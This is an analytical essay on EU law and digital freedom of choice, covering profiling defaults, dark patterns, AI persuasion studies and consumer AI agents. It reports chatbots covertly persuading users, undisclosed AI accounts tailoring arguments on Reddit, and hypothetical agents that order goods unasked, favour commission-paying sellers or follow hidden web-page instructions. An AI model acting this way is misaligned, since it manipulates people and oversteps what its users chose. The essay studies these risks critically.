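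Instagram already lets people edit the topics it has inferred they like. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* predicts that users will say they want this control but not use it, because they really want convenience. A list of topics also depends on profiling, so it would not satisfy Article 38 by itself.

A platform can also let others rank its content. The social network Bluesky allows anyone to build a feed, which users can pin next to the standard ones. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends academic papers. Each time a user opens it, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's operator, which returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky places no constraints on the list. A user who dislikes the result can swipe to a competitor's feed and keep her connections on the network, which gives her much more choice than an option to turn profiling on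 or off. However, the feed's operator learns when she visits and may have aims of its own.

Outside rankers can influence how users feel about politics. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports experiments in which researchers reordered posts on X to show 1,256 people more or less partisan hostility. Over ten days this changed how participants felt about the other party, yet they had a limited understanding of what the researchers had done. This supports the experiment's results, because participants were not just giving the expected answers. But it also suggests that users may not notice when a ranker they chose for its cooking videos starts to influence their politics.

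The strongest answer to low uptake is to switch profiling off by default and let people turn it on. This would protect people who never change their settings. If the results from X apply elsewhere, it would matter most for new users, whose choice of accounts to follow has not yet been influenced by an algorithm. But new users also need recommendations most, because they don't follow anyone yet. A platform could show them popular posts at first, or it could follow the EDPB's advice and ask them to choose between two equally prominent buttons when they sign up. People who haven't tried either feed would have little basis for choosing, though, so the platform would have to ask them again later.

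## Defaults, interfaces and persuasion that steer users

Most people leave settings alone, so a platform steers its users whether it turns profiling on or off by default. The layout of a screen, the timing of a message or an argument with a chatbot can also steer people in this way, without removing any of their options.

### How steering works

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. People keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort and partly because they read them as advice.

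An interface can steer people who don't want the default by making the alternative take more effort. A website may let visitors accept all tracking with one click but put the option to refuse three screens away. An app can also repeat a request until the user agrees. Someone who refuses notifications on Monday may be asked again on Thursday.

Fixed designs like these treat everyone alike. In *'Hypernudge': Big Data as a Mode of Regulation by Design* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung described steering that adapts to each person. A nudge changes how options appear without forbidding any of them or significantly changing their cost. A hypernudge is a nudge that software keeps adjusting, using data about the person. For example, a food delivery app might learn that a customer orders when he works late, and send him an offer at 9.15 on those evenings. If he ignores it, the software tries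 another time. He sees only the offer, and a regulator who opens the app sees a different one.

A chatbot can go further by asking why someone hesitates and answering that particular reason.

### What defaults and banners do

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 experiments with 73,675 participants. Defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average, a large effect for this kind of research, though in some experiments they had no effect or backfired.

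Johnson and Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When they had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default. Although the question was hypothetical, the last figure is a useful estimate of what people choose when no answer is preselected. In this study, the opt-in default moved people much further from that figure than the opt-out default did, even though opt-in sounds more respectful of choice.

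On website consent banners, the effort needed to refuse affects how many people consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues report that only 11.8% of the banners they collected from popular British websites met minimum requirements based on European law. They then showed different banners to 40 people as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting detailed options there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, although each person saw several designs.

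In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered Americans a dubious identity-protection plan. On a plain screen, 11.3% accepted. Mild dark patterns raised this to 25.8% and aggressive ones to 41.9%. Unlike the aggressive version, the mild one mostly did not make people angry, so a company that cares about its reputation has good reason to choose it.

### If all design steers, where is the line?

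No interface is completely neutral, because every button has to be placed somewhere and every setting has to start on or off. Companies can fairly say that a rule against all influence would ban design. Regulators therefore need narrower tests, and several already exist.

The easiest test to apply is symmetry, meaning that refusing should be as easy as accepting. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites let users accept cookies with one click but required several to refuse. An inspector can count clicks without deciding what users ought to want. Symmetry doesn't help with defaults, since a setting can't start both on and off. Instead, a company or regulator can compare a default with what people choose when no option is preselected.

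Conversation needs a different test. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process through deception. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act draw a similar line between manipulation and lawful persuasion. In a draft declaration, experts at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, encouraged states to hold public debates on which forms of persuasion are permissible, according to dig.watch's *Council of Europe drafts Declaration on the Manipulative Capabilities of Algorithmic Processes*.

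### What EU law prohibits now

The Declaration's commitment to "freely given, specific choices" uses two terms from the GDPR's definition of consent. Two other binding laws restrict steering users more directly.

Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair users' ability to make free and informed decisions. Nobody has to prove that a user suffered harm. The article lists three practices on which the Commission may issue guidance: giving one choice more prominence, asking again after a user has decided, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmark misled users about which accounts X had verified.

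But Article 25 covers only platforms, exempts small companies, and leaves out practices that EU consumer law or the GDPR already covers. It doesn't apply to a newspaper's cookie banner, for example, because the newspaper isn't a platform and the GDPR already covers the banner.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers any AI system but sets a much higher threshold. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. These must lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even without a manipulative technique. It also requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of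 it. Both provisions have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

A betting app might offer a bonus just as a gambler is about to quit. Either prohibition might apply if he is in debt and likely to lose his rent money, but neither does if he is likely to lose €5, even though the app influenced his decision in the same way. The Act's recitals count harm that accumulates over time, so losing €5 every night could eventually be enough. The Declaration sets no threshold of significant harm, and people can lose a choice without suffering such harm.

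### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU law on unfair commercial practices dates from 2005. It was written for a market without personalised offers or in-app purchases, as the memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. The Commission proposed the Act as a replacement on 11 November 2026. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions.

Article 10 uses wording close to the DSA's but would apply to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An annex would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Digital Fairness Act*), and screens that present a refusal as the wrong choice (Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). An authority would only have to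 show that a trader used a listed pattern. Since companies will look for unlisted patterns, the Commission could extend the list on its own. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and want it to cover offline practices too.

Apple, Google and TikTok, among others, told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) partly agrees. She works for EDRi, which campaigned for stronger rules, and accepts that current law often prohibits deceptive design. But she objects that authorities have had to prove unfairness through complicated assessments, and that the practices have spread despite the law.

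The proposal is weaker on defaults. Article 17 would require companies to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered having these features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted an opt-in. That group is not neutral, but research on defaults suggests that an opt-in and an opt-out would have very different results. The Commission's position is also a little awkward, because in July it took the preliminary view that Meta should turn off the same features by default under the DSA.

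The Commission's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but this was dropped before publication. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising contains only narrower bans, on profiling minors and on using sensitive data. The Declaration's signatories specifically promised to limit the exploitation of vulnerabilities and biases.

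| Rule | Who it binds | Must there be harm? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small ones | No | In force |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Anyone who supplies or uses the AI system | Yes, significant harm, at least as a likely result | In force |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Traders dealing with consumers online | No, but the design must be likely to deceive, manipulate or distort economic behaviour | Proposal; would apply 12 months after entry into force |

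Under the timetable in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the Digital Fairness Act will be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. The Act concerns only commercial practices, so it would not cover a political campaign's chatbot.

### Chatbots that argue

The evidence on chatbots is best for political persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against people with strong reasons to win, including four world debating champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

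| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did. Much of its advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. This complicates the idea that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect, because few people can check several hundred words of claims before the next reply arrives.

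People in these experiments knew they were in a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

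So rules against hidden influence, such as Article 5(1)(a), may not cover the more powerful kind, at least in politics. An open argument full of accurate facts is probably lawful, however persuasive it is. That seems right if the aim is to protect choice, since people can refuse or leave a debate. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate.

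But hidden persuasion can reach people who would have refused. If a popular chatbot covertly moved all its users by 1 point, an open campaign with a 21-point effect would have to reach about 5% of them to match it. The company that controls the chatbot could produce the covert shift with one instruction. The study also covers only one policy, and a view on economic policy may be harder to shift than a choice between two hotels.

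*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in covert persuasion in which University of Zurich researchers ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for four months. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored arguments to users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which the AI inferred from old posts. This comes close to a conversational version of Yeung's hypernudge. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the large effects measured in studies have carried over to real politics.

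Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do may help more than telling them it is a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 British policy positions and found that disclosing the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive. In one version, people saw its exact instructions beforehand. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning also gave some protection. In *Just the Facts* (2026), however, belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 9.1 points among people who knew the AI would try to persuade them, not detectably less than among people who were not warned. Only removing facts and counterarguments made a clear difference. A warning that weakened empty rhetoric but not good evidence would be close to ideal, but these experiments covered different subjects and do not establish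 that warnings work this way.

### A choice made once: browser signals

Someone who visits 100 websites that each ask about tracking every four months has to answer 300 times a year. If she always means to refuse but clicks the wrong button 5% of the time, she agrees to tracking 15 times by accident.

A browser signal replaces these answers with one setting. With Global Privacy Control, the best-known version, the browser attaches a short code to each page request, and the website treats it as an objection to selling or sharing the visitor's data. California requires businesses to honour such signals, and from 1 January 2027 browsers must offer the setting there. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because no law made websites obey it. Microsoft had also given advertisers an excuse to ignore it by switching it on by default in 2012, which let them say that it no longer expressed the user's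 choice.

In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission originally wanted websites to respect choices that users signal through their browsers, with an exception for news media. According to Barczentewicz, the Council's draft of May 2026 still included these browser signals, extended the duty to operating systems, and kept a six-month wait before a site could ask again after a refusal. The signals had been dropped by October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany and France had opposed the Commission's plan and warned of damage to the European economy. Germany also wanted to cut the Council's four-month wait between requests to three months.

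The Council instead kept the existing consent rules and added purposes that need no consent, such as measuring a site's audience. Some banners would disappear because sites would no longer have to ask. Users would click less, but they would lose the choice that the browser signals were meant to express. Parliament could still restore the signals.

A signal sent to every website works better for refusing tracking than for consenting to it. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, so one click agreeing to tracking by every website would hardly qualify, while a general refusal raises no such problem. Publishers have reason to worry, because many people who now click "accept" to get to an article would probably leave the refusal switched on. A user who wants to support a particular newspaper would need an easy way to make an exception for it.

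### Agents that buy and send messages

A personal AI agent acts on much looser instructions. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. *Fortune* reported that they can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request. Competitors include Meta's Muse. According to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October.

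Suppose Marta, the loan applicant from earlier sections, tells her agent to buy a washing machine for up to €500 and have it delivered by Friday. She has decided to buy a washing machine and to let the agent choose the model. But if the agent reads in her email that the old machine is making a noise and orders a new one unasked, it has made the decision for her, even if it picked the model she would have wanted. An instruction to "take care of the household" lies between these two cases. The vaguer the instruction, the harder it is to say she chose any particular purchase.

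Under Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, consumers using an AI agent for the first time would have to choose whether to confirm every contract it makes, only those that meet criteria such as a price limit, or none (Legal 500, *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, 2026). The provider therefore could not make full autonomy the default. Consumers could change their choice at any time.

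A spending limit caps Marta's losses but does little to prevent steering. If a good machine costs €420 and a similar one that earns the agent's provider a €30 commission costs €480, both are under her limit, so the limit wouldn't stop the agent from choosing the second. The proposal deals with this separately. If the provider is paid for suggesting a contract or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation, even if she had chosen full autonomy. Legal 500 compares this to the duty of loyalty a human agent owes a client.

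This is probably the best idea in the proposal, but it could end up like the cookie banner. An agent that earns commission on nearly everything would ask Marta to confirm nearly everything, and after a few weeks she might approve each request without reading it. The request would be more useful if it also showed her the €420 machine. Providers funded by subscriptions could avoid most of these interruptions, which gives them an advantage over those funded by commissions.

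The proposal does not fully settle who pays when an agent goes wrong. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, notes that sellers can also manipulate the agent, for example with hidden instructions on a web page. EU law protects people from dark patterns but has no equivalent protection for software that shops on their behalf. Busch has since praised the new rules on agents, but the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work, so he is not neutral.

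Article 26 covers contracts other than those for financial services, so it would not stop an agent from sending a message that its user never approved. Messages may need confirmation more than purchases do, because EU consumers can usually return something they bought online within 14 days, but a user can't take back an email in which their agent turned down a job.

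## Turning the principle into duties that can be checked

Most of the rules on choice described so far come from laws that courts can apply and regulators can enforce with fines. The Declaration has no such means of enforcement. Scholars disagree about whether such principles change behaviour. The Declaration's effect depends largely on whether its commitments are matched by binding legal duties and whether anybody checks that organisations comply.

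### Are principles any use?

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compared AI ethics with medical ethics, which also relies on a short list of principles. He argued that the principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe their patients loyalty. The profession also supports the principles with long-standing norms, tested methods for putting them into practice, and licensing bodies that can end a career. AI developers have little of this. For example, an engineer who builds a hiring screen works for a vendor, which works for the employer rather than the applicant.

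Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on broad principles can hide disagreement about what they mean. The promise not to pre-empt choices, for example, has at least three quite different readings.

In *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), Luke Munn called AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He meant that they are too contested to apply, cut off from how the industry works, and without consequences for anyone who ignores them. He also thought they did harm by diverting money and attention from more useful work such as auditing. "Toothless" is hard to dispute for the European principle, since it appears in a declaratory text that gives nobody a claim in court.

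Elizabeth Seger agrees in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) that principles make a poor starting point for detailed rules, because an engineer can't derive a design from a phrase like "respect autonomy". But she thinks they still matter, mainly because they gradually change what developers regard as acceptable. That is plausible, but the effect would be slow and very hard to test.

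Celeste (2025), in *Digital Constitutionalism, EU Digital Sovereignty Ambitions*, describes two roles for the Declaration that are easier to check. Its programmatic role is to set goals for later laws and policies, and its educational role is to make people aware of their rights.

The educational role has had little visible success so far. The European Commission's page on the Declaration offers a quiz game, but the share of Europeans who knew that their offline rights also apply online was 57% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 59% in 2025.

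Defenders of the Declaration's programmatic role can point to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the same three institutions proclaimed in 2000 without binding force. The Court of Justice began to cite the Charter in 2006, and it became binding in 2009. However, the Charter was written largely as a list of rights that a judge could apply. Celeste counts only five of the Declaration's 24 articles in that form, none of them in the chapter on freedom of choice.

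Like the AI Act, the 2024 regulation on digital identity cites the Declaration in its recitals. The regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026 and keeps its use voluntary, so a binding duty with a deadline now matches one of the Declaration's commitments. But the Commission proposed the wallet in June 2021, before it drafted the Declaration. Celeste acknowledges that the Declaration partly spells out the thinking behind laws that were already in preparation.

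No major court ruling on automated decisions appears to depend on the Declaration. The Court of Justice decided both *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* under the GDPR.

So the sceptics seem right that the Declaration constrains nobody by itself. Its best remaining use is as a standard for judging the governments and institutions that signed it, which requires someone to measure what they do.

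### What the Commission counts

Celeste describes reporting as the "soft tool" for making sure the signatories keep their promises. The European Commission's 2025 monitoring report found more than 2,000 initiatives across the EU that implement the Declaration. Only 282 of them concern freedom of choice, compared with 1,245 for solidarity and inclusion.

The report counts very different national actions on algorithms and AI as initiatives, including Swedish guidelines on generative AI for public bodies, a summit in Paris, and a memorandum in which Latvia agreed to work with Microsoft on a national AI centre. These may be worthwhile, but none gives a person a way to refuse an automated decision or reach a human. The Commission cautions that the number of initiatives does not fully reflect how well a right is protected.

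For that reason it also commissioned an independent study, which the European Commission's *Digital Decade 2025* (2025) page presents, to estimate results in practice. The study combined available statistics, governments' own reports and survey answers into a percentage for each chapter. Freedom of choice scored 63%, slightly above the average of 61%. The score is an average of whatever data existed for five of the chapter's eight commitments, not the share of people's choices that organisations respected. The monitoring report does not name the five, so it is unclear whether they include the commitment on pre-empting choices.

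The country results raise further doubts. Poland scored especially well on freedom of choice, at 78%. Yet in June 2025, 16 months after the deadline, it still had not appointed the national regulator that the DSA requires. The score uses 2023 data, so it could not have reflected this, but a measure that leaves out whether a regulator exists provides little evidence of whether anyone can enforce the rules.

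The other main source is the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. *The Digital Decade 2025* (European Commission, 2025) surveyed 26,319 people in February and March 2025, face to face or by video. It asked them how well digital rights and principles were applied in their country for "getting effective freedom of choice online, also when interacting with artificial intelligence", with chatbots and digital assistants as examples.

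| Year | Said freedom of choice was well applied |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 49% |
| 2024 | 52% |
| 2025 | 53% |

In 2025 another 30% said that it was not well applied, which leaves about 17% with no opinion. Malta was the most positive country, at 74%, and Greece was the most sceptical, with 42% answering negatively. The questionnaire marks this item as modified since 2024, so the one-point rise may not reflect a change in opinion.

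The larger problem is that people can answer the question only from the interactions they know about. Someone might say "fairly well" because she can choose between several chatbots, even if software rejected her job application last month without her knowledge. A country where employers hide their systems could therefore score better than one where employers disclose them.

Opinions can also change for reasons unrelated to the rules. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) reports that 51% of Europeans thought their digital rights were well protected in early 2026, up from 44% a year earlier. At that time, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet started to apply.

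None of the figures that the Commission reports for Chapter III counts pre-empted choices, and one of its better-developed indicators may even encourage governments to remove a choice. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) scores public services on how many steps people can complete online. The EU average for citizens was 84.6 out of 100 in 2025, and the target is 100. The score does not include an offline route, so a government could close its last service counter without losing points. The same document warns that putting digital services first can disadvantage people with disabilities, weak digital skills or complex needs.

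Monitoring has also become less detailed. The European Commission's *2025 State of the Digital Decade package* (2025) included a separate report on the Declaration, but in 2026 the Commission included only "updates" in a general annex. None of the annex's headings concerns freedom of choice, and its pages on protecting people online deal mainly with disinformation, hostile messages and children's safety.

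### From commitments to measurements

Each of the six commitments on AI has a related binding duty. The commitment on pre-empting choices has two rows in the table below because one law covers decisions and another covers steering.

| Commitment | Nearest binding duty | Who owes it | What could be measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Promote human-centric AI | AI Act, Article 27: assess the effect on fundamental rights before use (from December 2027) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Share of planned systems that changed after the assessment | Publication of the full assessment |
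| (b) Transparency | AI Act, Article 50: tell people that they are dealing with AI | Suppliers | Share of users who know, when asked, that it is software | Until December 2027, the AI Act's duty to tell people about high-risk decisions |
| (c) Adequate datasets and human supervision | AI Act, Articles 10, 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Suppliers and organisations that use the system | Error rates by group; share of wrong results that reviewers catch | A minimum standard for reviewers; a duty to review each decision |
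| (d) No pre-empted choices: decisions | GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that decides | Share of significant decisions with no real human involvement; time to reach a human; uptake of the human route | A duty to ask the person first if an employee approves the result |
| (d) No pre-empted choices: steering | DSA, Articles 25 and 38 | Online platforms; for Article 38, only very large platforms and search engines | Clicks needed to accept and to refuse; uptake of a feed without profiling | Equivalent rules for other services |
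| (e) Safe systems | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 (from December 2027) | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents and the time taken to fix them | A duty to report a lost choice as an incident |
| (f) Ethical research | Horizon Europe regulation, Article 19 | Researchers with EU funding | Share of projects that changed after ethics review | Private research without EU funding |

The EU institutions made the promises, but nearly all the duties fall on other organisations. People can expect the signatories to pass the missing rules and enforce the existing ones. A fair report on the Declaration would therefore also count inspections, completed investigations and the time they took.

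Some of these measurements are easy to misread. For example, a regulator might ask what share of human reviews change the outcome. Suppose two banks each review 10,000 automated loan decisions.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of them that reviewers catch | 90% | 9% |
| Decisions changed | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions left | 10 | 910 |

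Reviewers at two hypothetical banks change 0.9% of the software's decisions and never overturn a correct one. Bank A has good software and careful reviewers, while Bank B has worse software and reviewers who miss most errors. An auditor could tell the banks apart by adding 100 fictitious files with known errors to each review queue. Bank A's reviewers would correct about 90 and Bank B's about nine.

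Airport security already tests screeners this way. X-ray machines add images of weapons to scans of real bags and record how many the screeners notice. The method has limits, because reviewers take more care if they suspect a test, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. It would still test the bank's reviewers directly, which a written oversight policy does not do.

Companies will also try to improve any number that a regulator publishes. If the regulator publishes only the time to reach a human, a firm can answer quickly with staff who can't change anything. If the regulator also published the share of problems solved on the first contact, firms would gain less from doing this.

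The European Commission will review the Digital Decade targets in 2027 and could add measures like these then. It could start with public services, where governments can collect the data without a new duty on companies. For each service, governments could report whether people can still get it from a human, how long that takes and how many people use that option.

### Who should do the work?

Most rights in this field require the affected person to act, by reading the notice, choosing the setting, asking for the explanation or filing the complaint. Daniel Solove called this approach "privacy self-management" in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). He argued that it fails even with well-informed people, because too many organisations hold data about each of them, and because the harm often comes from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless when people agreed to share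 them.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made a similar case about explanations. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", since people mostly lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation. They put more hope in impact assessments, certification and privacy built into the design.

Critics of the Declaration see the same weakness. In *Digital rights revisited* (2023), Open Future says that the Declaration reflects a limited approach to digital rights and that the dominant idea of those rights deals poorly with socio-economic and environmental harms. Jaap-Henk Hoepman, whom Celeste cites, objects that the Declaration gives people agency instead of protecting them.

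The alternatives act on the system and don't depend on each person's effort:

- **Bans** rule out a practice for everyone, as with the AI Act's prohibitions on harmful manipulation.
- **Prior assessment** makes an organisation look for problems before it starts. The GDPR already requires this for extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions.
- **Audits** examine many decisions together, so they can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see.
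- **Collective actions** let one organisation sue for many people. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR allows national laws under which consumer groups can sue without a mandate from anyone affected.

The earlier example of an organisation that corrects only 6% of its errors through appeals supports this approach.

But structural duties also fail if nobody enforces them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation, but applicants and researchers cannot tell who is complying. Europe's prior assessments have a similar weakness, because the GDPR does not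 require organisations to publish them.

Solove also saw a drawback to moving away from consent. If a regulator decides which uses of data are acceptable, it takes that decision away from people who would have consented. This matters especially for a principle about choice, because some applicants prefer software to a human they don't trust.

Which tasks should fall to the person affected depends on what that person can know. Only Marta, the loan applicant from the earlier sections, knows whether she would rather wait two days for a human decision, so that should be her choice. She can't know whether the bank's model treats women worse or whether five other lenders use it. Someone with access to thousands of files has to check that, whether or not she complains.

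The two kinds of remedy can also support each other. In the case against Meta, a campaign group's lawsuit changed the feed settings for Dutch users, who could then each make a lasting choice.

### The missing standard for human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight, but engineers need more precise requirements. EU law normally provides this detail through harmonised standards, which are technical documents that private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A supplier that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it complies with the part of the law the standard covers.

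In May 2023 the Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in ten areas, including human oversight. They missed the April 2025 deadline. That October they adopted emergency measures, such as letting a draft skip its final vote if an earlier vote went well, and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

The delay in the standards is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. Meanwhile, suppliers have to design products without knowing what will be enough to comply, and people affected by the systems wait longer for protection. If the standards are delayed again, the Commission can write common specifications itself, which it might do faster but with less technical expertise.

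The method also faces the objection that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies, as Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). National standards organisations cast the votes there, and companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings. Consumer groups and trade unions may take part, but they have far fewer people to send. Deciding how many errors a reviewer may miss before oversight stops being effective partly means deciding how much harm to accept, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

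A standard could leave that decision to lawmakers and still be useful. It could specify how to run a test with planted errors and require suppliers to publish the results, so that an employer comparing two hiring tools could see which one its recruiters are more likely to correct. At a minimum it should require a test with people, because checking that an override button exists doesn't show whether anyone uses it.

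### Cost and innovation

In 2021 the Commission estimated that the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels research institute that had helped produce the underlying cost figures, replied that the think tank had treated the costs of high-risk systems as if they applied to all AI.

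The critics were wrong about the total, but the official figure for human oversight looks too low, as businesses argue. The Commission expected an organisation that uses a high-risk system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. At €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours, enough to review 1,200 files at ten minutes each. A bank that wanted a person to read 10,000 refusals would need about 1,670 hours, which would cost about €67,000.

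Whether review costs too much depends on the decision. Ten minutes of review costs less than €7 per file, which is under 0.1% of Marta's €8,000 loan but most of the first payment on a €10-a-month phone contract.

The objectors have a better argument about fixed costs, since a start-up with three customers may need the same documents and tests as a vendor with 3,000. Lawmakers could tie the most expensive duties to the number of people a system affects. That would also focus scrutiny on shared models, which can shut someone out everywhere.

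There is little evidence on how the rules affect innovation. According to the European Commission, nearly 20% of EU companies use AI, and adoption grew by 48% in 2025. The Commission attributes small firms' difficulties to a lack of skills, data, infrastructure and resources. These figures are inconclusive because the most expensive duties did not yet apply and the Commission is assessing the effects of its own policies. They suggest, however, that the laws already in force have not stopped companies from adopting AI.

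Companies also complain of overlapping laws, and the Commission presents the Digital Omnibus as the answer. EDRi replies that simplification should mean better enforcement, more support for regulators and clearer explanations of existing duties, without reopening the safeguards. Companies would benefit from some of this too. A bank now has to guess what a court will consider "meaningful", but it could plan ahead if it knew which test its reviewers had to pass.
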